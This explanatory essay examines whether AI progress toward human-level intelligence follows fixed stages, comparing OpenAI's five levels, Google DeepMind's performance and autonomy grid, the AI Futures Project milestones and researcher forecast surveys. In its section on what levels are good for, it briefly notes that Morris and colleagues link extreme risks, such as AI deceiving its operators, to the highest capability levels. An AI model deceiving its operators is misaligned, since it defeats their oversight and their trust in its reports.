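# Does the path to human-level AI have fixed steps, and how far along it are large language models?

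## What does it mean to say that AI is part of the way to human level?

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, remembering, planning and using language. Researchers and companies mostly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean the same thing or something close to it. People who ask how close it is are usually thinking of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict each next word in a text, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to make the right word more likely. After training on a large part of the written internet, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it to follow instructions, reason at length before answering, and use tools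 such as a search engine.

In August 2026 Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told TIME that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), reporting on the interview, called the figure an internal estimate and pointed out that no universal scale exists to back it. That criticism is fair and applies to many similar claims, because stating progress as a percentage requires defining both the endpoint and what is being measured along the way.

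### Where is the finish line?

People wanted to build human-level AI before the term AGI existed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

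Older descriptions of human-level AI included physical tasks. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the "coffee test" requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept failing at tasks such as turning doorknobs and doing laundry. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers then dropped the physical world from their definitions. AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which brought the goal closer without any improvement in the machines.

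Current definitions of human-level AI still differ a great deal. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions.

How close AI is to human level depends on which humans it is compared with, and researchers choose different groups. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in an expert survey from the early 2010s that is now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and they distinguish a system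 above the median person in all ten of their cognitive faculties from one at the 99th percentile in all ten. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), ask for the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", but a full score on their test represents mastery of everything on it, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), compare machines with skilled adults. Their "Competent" level is set at the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the scheme. Restricting the comparison to skilled adults can raise the standard considerably. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray, for example, so a machine could surpass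 the median adult at that task years before it matched the median radiologist.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic value because they want to measure the mind of one educated person, and they note that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, requires a system to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick concedes that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, and he still judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" meets it.

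Surveys of AI researchers show most clearly how much the wording matters, because the same profession is judging the same technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. For the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation, it gave a 50% chance by 2116, as Aguilera Briones reports. An earlier survey of 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found that asking about occupations produced much later dates.

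But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. The 69-year gap between them suggests that the respondents had no definite endpoint in mind and pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation". It can hardly reflect a real difference in how much progress each requires. The forecasts are now old, but updating them would not fix this problem.

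Estimates of how far along LLMs are differ most because of the conditions placed on human-level AI. *How Far Are We from AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) requires AGI to be comparable to human intelligence in both effectiveness and efficiency. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, takes a similar view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet. By that standard, LLMs have a long way to go. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, however, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first LLMs. He separates how general a system is from how good it is. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early LLM was general but not very good, and generality is what the "G" in AGI stood for.

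Some people don't define the endpoint. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Half of what?

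Even if everyone agreed on what counts as human-level AI, "halfway" could mean that half the abilities are present, half the research is done, or half the time has passed. People easily confuse these meanings because someone walking at a steady pace covers half the distance in half the time.

Different measures of progress can disagree in research. Imagine a team of ten researchers that sets out in 2000 to build a machine with ten abilities. By 2010, after 100 researcher-years, five of the abilities work. The other five will take another 900 researcher-years because one of them is extremely hard, though nobody knows this yet. The team then gets much more funding, grows to 300 people, and finishes in three years. In 2010, the project was halfway there by number of abilities, a tenth of the way by work, and about three-quarters of the way by time.

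| What one counts | Done by 2010 | Whole project | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Research | 100 researcher-years | 1,000 researcher-years | 10% |
| Time | 10 years | 13 years | 77% |

All three answers are correct. If the money had never come, the same ten people would have needed 90 more years, and the time figure for 2010 would have been 10%, even though the machine would have been exactly the same. At the time, the team could have calculated only the first figure, because the other two depend on totals that would be known only when the project was finished.

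Measuring progress by time also requires choosing a starting year, and the choice changes the result. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by around the following summer he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If 2028 is right and the count starts with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, then 2026 is 97% of the way there. If the count starts in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, it is 82%. With the surveyed researchers' date of 2047, the figures drop to 77% and 30%.

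Counting abilities has the advantage that one can test for them today, but the count depends on what one treats as a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues each list ten, but the lists differ. Mathematics and speed each make up a tenth of the Hendrycks list. Burnell and colleagues don't treat mathematics as a separate faculty, and they leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They list attention and social cognition as separate faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several abilities. If a model improves only at mathematics, how much closer it gets to AGI therefore depends on which list one uses.

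Chen's 80% could be a claim about abilities, research or time. It could also be a feeling.

### Three pictures of the path

Any such number depends on a picture of what lies between current AI and human-level AI. The simplest picture is a staircase, where every system climbs the same steps in the same order. Staged models, which describe AI progress as a series of named levels, suggest this picture, whether or not their inventors hold it. Burnell and colleagues say that the DeepMind levels treat intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, which is not much like a staircase. "Step two of five" would mean 40% only if the order were fixed and the steps were equally high, measured in abilities, research or years, and naming the steps doesn't establish either condition.

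The path could also have a prerequisite order, in which some steps must come before others and the rest can come in any sequence. When building a house, for example, the foundation must come before the walls and the walls before the roof, but the plumber and the electrician can come in either order. Human cognition seems to have a similar structure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, cites psychological research for the view that reasoning depends on working memory and learning on durable long-term memory.

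These dependencies hold in a child, who learns and lives at the same time, but they may not hold in a system that is trained first and used later. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. A person who could store no new memories would never have learned calculus, but GPT-5 learned its mathematics during training, and the zero concerns what it can retain from its experiences afterwards.

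If building human-level AI is like building a house, it is possible to express progress as a percentage, but this requires a complete list of parts, a weight for each part, and a rule for compensability, the degree to which a high score on one ability may offset a low score on another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. Missing foundations also set a house back more than missing curtains, even if each is one item on the list, because other work depends on the foundations.

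The third picture is open country with several routes across it. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems will have processes that humans lack. If so, the human list of parts describes one route among others. Hendrycks and colleagues also name types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, so these types have no fixed place in the order, as they would on a staircase. They include systems that can run large cyberattacks and systems that can do all of AI research without human help.

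Developers may already be using an alternative route to long-term memory. LLMs that store no lasting memories can still read a great deal at once, so developers give them whole codebases or long histories every time. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the missing ability and breaks down on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who believes there are several routes to human-level AI may answer that a good enough workaround is another way of having a memory. If there are several routes, putting a percentage on progress requires knowing which one the field is on, how long it is, and that it isn't a dead end. We can't learn any of this from how close current models' abilities are to human abilities.

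There may not be a single goal to measure progress toward. "There’s no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that abilities can conflict with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor at long-term planning. If that holds for minds in general, no mind can have every ability at its maximum, and it is meaningless to say that AI is part of the way to such a mind.

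### Chillies and milligrams

For a percentage to make sense, the scale must also show how far apart its levels are. An ordinal scale only ranks things. For example, if a menu marks each curry with one to five chillies, a two-chilli curry is hotter than a one-chilli curry and milder than a three-chilli one, but the rating doesn't mean it is 40% as hot as a five-chilli curry. The ratings also don't tell us whether mixing equal amounts of one-chilli and five-chilli curry would make a three-chilli curry.

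Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, can be measured in milligrams. Milligrams are equal units, and zero milligrams means there is no capsaicin, so it makes sense to take averages or to say that one chilli has half as much as another. But a chilli with half as much capsaicin may not taste half as hot.

Levels of AI rank systems without measuring the distance between them. Percentiles look more like measurements of quantity, but they show how many people a system beats, not by how much, so the climb from the 50th to the 90th percentile could be long or short. Test points fall somewhere between a ranking and a measurement. They start at zero and can be added up, but a point for memory equals a point for mathematics only because the people who wrote the test decided so, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

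In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's o1 model at level two of OpenAI's five-level scale. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI, while Fourati scored it at 24%. Fourati used almost the same data, taking the ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published, but combined them by a different rule. A plain average of the scores Fourati used is 58%.

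## Which staged models have been proposed, and what do their stages measure?

OpenAI's scale, on which Altman put o1 at level two, became public in July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that OpenAI had presented the scale to staff at a company meeting and that a spokesperson then described it to the press. Google DeepMind and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have also published staged models. The three models differ in what they measure and in whether their stages must come in order.

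### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders drew up the five levels, which they considered a work in progress, and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for comments. Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document with a short definition of each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists these definitions. Some of these short definitions are much easier to satisfy than the fuller descriptions in Bloomberg's article.

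| Level | OpenAI's short definition | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can converse with people |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
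| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

Whether AI has reached a level can depend on which description one uses. The short definition of level four is AI that can aid in invention. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, meets that definition, and it came out before ChatGPT, when most people had not yet used a decent chatbot. The fuller description is more demanding, but it doesn't specify how important the innovations must be or how much help the system may have. Axios suspected that AI companies were only replacing one vague term with another, since "reasoning" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

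The levels also measure different things. Level one is about how people communicate with a system, level two how well it solves problems, level three how long it can work alone, level four whether its results are new, and level five how large a job it can take on. A system could improve in any of these ways without improving in the others.

David Manheim made this objection within days in a LessWrong post, *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's "Human Level" Superintelligence Hierarchy* (2024). He pointed out that many organisations run grocery stores or taxi companies without employing anyone with a doctorate, so doing the work of an organisation (level five) doesn't always require problem-solving at a doctoral level (level two). Plenty of people also work independently at jobs that need no doctorate. Manheim saw no way to predict whether OpenAI's next big model would be an agent that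 couldn't reason at a doctoral level, an innovator that couldn't work alone for days, or an organisation that couldn't innovate. He concluded that the five "levels" are separate applications or outcomes.

There is still a case for putting reasoners before agents. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time, while at 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time. Better reasoning could therefore turn a system that usually fails at long jobs into one that usually completes them. But this only supports putting reasoners before agents, and it doesn't show that the reasoning has to be at a doctoral level. It gives no reason to put agents before innovators, because a system could have a new idea in a single answer without being able to work for days.

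Bloomberg's article lists the levels in order but gives no argument that they must be reached in that order. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, thought OpenAI could just as well skip a level or two and suddenly announce AGI.

Goldman also noticed that AGI is not on the list. It could be level five, level four or an unlisted level six. Manheim argued that the upper levels describe AI beyond human level. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains. Bostrom wrote that an intellect could do this by being much faster, being much better in quality, or combining many smaller intelligences. Manheim thought that even a level-two system arguably qualified on speed, since it would solve doctoral-level problems far faster than a person and could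 draw on far more memorised knowledge. Innovators might qualify on quality, and an AI organisation with many parts would qualify by combination.

Manheim acknowledged that OpenAI might mean only systems as capable as people or ordinary organisations. His case against level four is weak on that reading, because people innovate all the time. His case against level five still holds, because no single person can do all of Toyota's work. An AI that could would be far more capable than any individual human, even if its cars were no better than Toyota's.

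Since Altman's remark about o1, which referred to the scale, OpenAI's leaders have made larger claims without using the levels. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In 2024 such a declaration would have had legal consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, as Goldman explained at the time. Brockman said the term no longer triggers anything in a contract. Neither account of his remarks includes a level, and readers can't infer one because OpenAI never said which level is AGI.

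### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their levels in November 2023, eight months before OpenAI's became public. Every one of their levels measures how a system's performance compares with people's. A second dimension, generality, separates "narrow" systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from "general" ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. A system's level and generality together place it in one cell of a grid.

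| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
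| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (first called Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

A general system earns a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading chatbots were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots level one overall, or "Emerging AGI".

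That rating was an estimate, because the paper proposes no test. Morris and colleagues thought that choosing the tasks was too complex for one group. Burnell and colleagues' 2026 list of ten faculties is one attempt to say what a test should cover. Morris and colleagues also declined to set the share of tasks that a system must pass. The taxonomy requires "most" tasks, but in discussing a future test they expect a "very high percentage", though probably less than 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks would be at level two by the first standard but only level one by the second. A system can therefore be partway to a level without the rating showing it.

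The same system can even be at two levels at once, depending on who uses it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work, and some bought prompts from people who could. Morris and colleagues thought the system might be only Competent for most users.

Any system that reaches a higher performance level meets the standards of the lower ones by definition, because a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults also outperforms 50% of them. AI development could still skip a level, since a developer could replace a level-one model with a level-three model without ever building a level-two model.

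Morris and colleagues say that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that it may speed up once systems can learn new skills. Their scheme also allows narrow and general systems to advance at different rates. AlphaFold was already superhuman at its one task when no general system had reached the Competent level. They use the levels to rate systems, not to predict the order in which abilities will arrive. But they think the order matters for safety, since a system that became very good at chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous. An overall level wouldn't reveal this, so they want developers to publish a system's levels on different kinds of tasks as well.

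The distance between two levels also varies from task to task. It varies most between levels one and two, because level one compares a system with unskilled people and level two compares it with skilled ones. For translating English into Finnish, an unskilled person knows no Finnish and would need years of study to match the median translator. For telling cats from dogs, nearly everyone is skilled, so the step is tiny.

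Generality has a much coarser scale than performance, with only two values. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to describe and test AI agents, reports this criticism from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead proposes five levels of generality for AI agents. The extra levels would help classify a system that had mastered half of all cognitive tasks and none of the others, which fits neither of the original columns well.

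Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 AI is a tool for minor parts of a task, at level 2 a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3 an equal collaborator. At level 4 AI leads the work with human guidance, and at level 5 it acts fully autonomously. Axios overlooked this scale when it wrote that neither company's five levels mention AI acting on its own initiative.

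More capable AI makes more autonomy possible, but people can decide against it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a learner driver, who will need a car that doesn't drive itself even when cars can drive themselves everywhere. Rating performance and autonomy separately also avoids a problem with OpenAI's list, which puts working alone at a level between reasoning and innovation. An AI that produced excellent inventions but couldn't work alone for an afternoon would be at level four of that list without having reached level three. On the DeepMind scales, it would rate high for performance at inventing and low for autonomy.

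### From automated coder to superintelligence

OpenAI has also set goals that have little to do with its five levels. In 2025 Altman said the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Bellan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025). These goals concern how much AI research a machine can do. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario AI 2027, builds a sequence of stages on the same idea in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its forecasters have mostly replaced the term AGI with milestones they can define more precisely.

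Their first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. It alone would get as much coding done as the project's human coders would without AI. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which could also do the rest of AI research and would make human researchers obsolete. It would need to match the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

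The share of AI research that a machine can do defines these two milestones. The other three compare AI with people:

- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

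"Twice as much" requires a scale with equal units, like the milligrams of capsaicin. The forecasters have such a scale for research taste, because they compare researchers by the value each gets per experiment they choose. It is hard to imagine a similar unit that covers virtually all cognitive tasks. For poetry, we would have to measure how far the best poet is ahead of the median professional, and then whether a machine is twice as far ahead. The forecasters warn that their model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

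This sequence makes a stronger claim about order than the DeepMind levels do, because each stage is supposed to help bring about the next. Once AI does all the coding, the project can run experiments faster. Faster experiments improve AI, including its research taste, until it can take over the research too and improve AI further. The forecasters consider these "natural stages" because new dynamics appear at the milestones, although the same formulas apply throughout.

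Part of the order again follows from the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research, including the coding, so it must also be an automated coder. But the two milestones could arrive on the same day. The forecasters say the second stage will be shorter if research taste is already good when coding becomes fully automatic. If taste were already as good as the best human's by then, there would be no second stage.

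The next two milestones could come in either order. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human at one job, while a top-human-expert-dominating AI only has to match the best human at each of a great many jobs. Superintelligence requires both, if AI research counts among "virtually all" cognitive tasks. The milestones are therefore ordered by which ones are prerequisites for others.

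Reaching one milestone doesn't guarantee that the next will follow soon. In some of the forecasters' simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the project gets more computing power.

AI could also advance along this sequence without advancing on the DeepMind grid. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, wouldn't be surprised if LLMs had come only a small part of the way to human level at continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge and skills after deployment. But he finds it plausible that vastly scaled-up current systems could automate all or almost all AI research. If so, an AI might make every AI researcher obsolete while still counting as Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale.

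### A third of the way

When OpenAI's levels became public, Tom's Guide described AI in a headline as "only a third of the way there". The original headline survives on the site's forum as *OpenAI has 5 steps to AGI*, but the article is now called *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* and has "5 steps to reach superintelligence" in its subtitle. Tom's Guide thus gave the same five steps two different endpoints, AGI and superintelligence, which lends some support to Manheim's complaint.

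The article doesn't explain the one-third figure. OpenAI had placed itself at level one, close to level two. If each of the five levels counts as 20%, level one is 20% of the way and level two is 40%, so one third would put AI two-thirds of the way from level one to level two. The count could also start at level one, since AI was already there. That would leave four steps, and AI would be less than 25% of the way because it hadn't finished the first.

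These figures are meaningless because the levels only rank systems. The 40% for level two assumes that the steps are equal, that the list ends at human level, and that a system partway through a step has made no progress on it.

The number of levels is also a choice. A reader on the Tom's Guide forum complained that OpenAI had jammed too much into its first three levels, which could have been four or five. Feng and colleagues went the other way and proposed only three levels of AGI. Their first covers the state of the art in 2024. Their second can replace people in solving many tasks, but people still have to help create it. The third, "Ultimate AGI", no longer needs them for that. Dividing the level reached by the number of levels gives very different results:

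| Staged model | Systems it was applied to | Level or milestone reached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own, July 2024 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Morris and colleagues | Chatbots of 2023 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Feng and colleagues | State of the art, 2024 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| AI Futures Project | State of the art, December 2025 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The most advanced systems in the table get the lowest figure. The arithmetic in the Tom's Guide headline would have been correct on Feng and colleagues' scale.

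The AI Futures forecasts show how unequal the steps could be. When the automated coder arrives, AI will have completed a fifth of the steps to superintelligence. But in December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance that the remaining steps would take less than three years in total. If they do, someone who hears "20%" and expects a long wait will be misled.

Assumptions about what happens halfway to a milestone can also be wrong. The model behind AI 2027 has a more demanding first milestone, the superhuman coder, which can do the work of a coding staff with 30 copies of every coder, each as good as the best and 30 times as fast. To estimate how much weaker systems would speed up AI research before then, the forecasters assumed that a system halfway there in training compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute, would provide half as many doublings of research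 speed. For example, if the superhuman coder made research four times as fast (two doublings), the halfway system would make it twice as fast (one doubling).

They later decided that the intermediate systems would help much less. About half of this reduction came from fixing a bug and half from changing the assumption. The reduction and a correction for research getting harder as it advances moved their forecast for the superhuman coder about two years later.

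### What levels are good for

People can use levels without measuring the distance between them. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have four biosafety levels, and a scientist who knows the level knows which precautions to take, without needing to know whether level two is half as dangerous as level four. Anthropic borrowed this idea in 2023 for the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Morris and colleagues describe. Each level combined a set of dangerous capabilities with the measures the company should take to contain or deploy a system that had them.

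Morris and colleagues want their levels to help policymakers in a similar way. They expect Expert AGI to cause job losses and economic disruption, but to reduce the harm from AI that does its tasks badly. They associate the most extreme risks, such as AI deceiving its operators, mainly with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. A government that agreed could prepare help for workers before the Expert level and demand stricter controls before the Exceptional one. It could do this without a percentage, but it would need a reliable test of whether a system had crossed each threshold.

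A shared vocabulary also helps people see what they disagree about. In the DeepMind scheme, Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI is already here corresponds to Emerging AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter corresponds to Exceptional AGI. People holding these two views could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Morris and colleagues place several other definitions, including Legg's, at Competent AGI. They cite the levels of driving automation as a precedent, because a standard set of levels made it easier to discuss progress and policy for self-driving cars.

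The usefulness of this vocabulary depends on the tests used to assign the levels. Aguilera Briones praises the DeepMind levels for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but objects that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or their tests. Choosing the tests, certifying systems and revising the levels all remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also builds some of the systems that the levels would rate.

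## Do AI abilities arrive in a fixed order?

If AI abilities had a fixed order, the people who build AI would be the most likely to know it. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and four colleagues surveyed them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* listed 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and each respondent estimated when machines would reach a few of them. The respondents had no modern LLM to go by, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-2 until 2019. We can now compare the order they expected with the actual order.

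### Theorems before laundry

For eight of the milestones, the table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of success at 50%.

| Milestone | 50% date, as of 2016 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop employee | 2022 | Robots shown in 2024 and 2025 could fold laundry, but more slowly than people |
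| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers in 2022 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | LLMs such as GPT-4 could do this for major languages by 2023 |
| Write a history essay that gets a high grade at school | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam with essay questions in 2023 |
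| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No confirmed case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts in October 2026; referees have yet to judge them |

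Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits the 352 respondents with predicting the AI revolution. He has a good case for language, since machines could transcribe speech, translate and write school essays one to three years earlier than the respondents predicted. Apart from folding laundry and writing a bestseller, the other six milestones also came in roughly the order they expected.

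The predicted gaps between the milestones were far off, though. In 2023, the researchers expected 24 years to pass between AI writing a good school essay and AI getting a top score in the Putnam mathematics competition, but it took about two.

The last row is the least certain. The milestone requires a machine to choose its own theorems and prove them, routinely and without help. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites OpenAI's release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and the accompanying manuscripts. OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Even if many of those proofs are wrong, machines have come close to this milestone about three decades early.

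The bestseller may not be a real exception to the order. The researchers were forecasting when a task would become feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 round of the survey, described a feasible task as something one of the best-funded laboratories could do within a year if it chose. No laboratory seems to have tried to get a novel onto a bestseller list, which also takes a publisher, publicity and readers who don't mind that an AI wrote the book.

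Laundry is a real exception. The researchers thought it one of the easier items, and robotics companies have certainly tried.

In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, researchers still expected machines to master physical work before mathematics. They expected a machine to do laundry within 10 years, install the wiring in a new house within 17, prove publishable theorems within 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. So far, AI has made more progress in mathematics than in electrical work.

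The respondents also tended to put their own profession last. Depending on where they had studied, their 2016 estimates of the time until automation were 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 31 to 46 for surgeons, and 80 to 124 for AI researchers. The 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and more respondents named one in computing or mathematics than in any other field. The AI Futures Project's milestones, which also come from people who know AI research well, contradict this order, because AI takes over AI research before it matches the best experts at everything else.

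Such forecasts can support only a rough order. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints some of the answers from 2016. Fourteen people estimated how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of being able to fold laundry, and their answers ranged from one year to 100. For the bestseller, 15 answers ranged from 10 years to 90. Different people also answered about different milestones, so possibly no respondent believed in the order in the table.

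Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of this happening by a given year, and their combined answer put a 50% chance 34 years away.

Researchers answered the latest round of the survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The gap between the two forecasts had shrunk only from 69 years to 56. Compared with that gap, a difference of two or three years between the forecasts for speech and essays means very little.

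### What people find easy

Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but couldn't match one-year-olds at seeing and moving about.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, and we now do these things so well that we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and we are still bad at it, so a machine needs less skill to match us.

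The paradox explains why machines could prove theorems before they could do laundry, but it doesn't give a full order. People understand a friend in a noisy bar about as effortlessly as they pick up a shirt, but machines learned to transcribe noisy speech years before they did research mathematics. It is also easy to notice only the cases that fit the paradox. Nobody calls it a paradox that adding two and two is easy for both people and machines, or that running a country is hard for both.

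*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues instead that AI progresses quickly where there is plenty of training data and a good way to score the results, and stalls where these are lacking. This explanation fits the milestones better than evolution does. The internet is full of text and subtitled speech, and a computer can check many proofs automatically, but hardly anyone has recorded how their fingers move when they handle a shirt. The paper is mostly about a less obvious gap in the data, the mental processes that shape people's behavior but are hard to infer from it. For example, a model trained on finished essays gets very little information about how the writers decided what to say.

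If this is right, the order in which AI abilities arrive depends on what people happen to have written down, recorded and scored. Developers could change this order, unlike the order in which children learn, by paying for different data.

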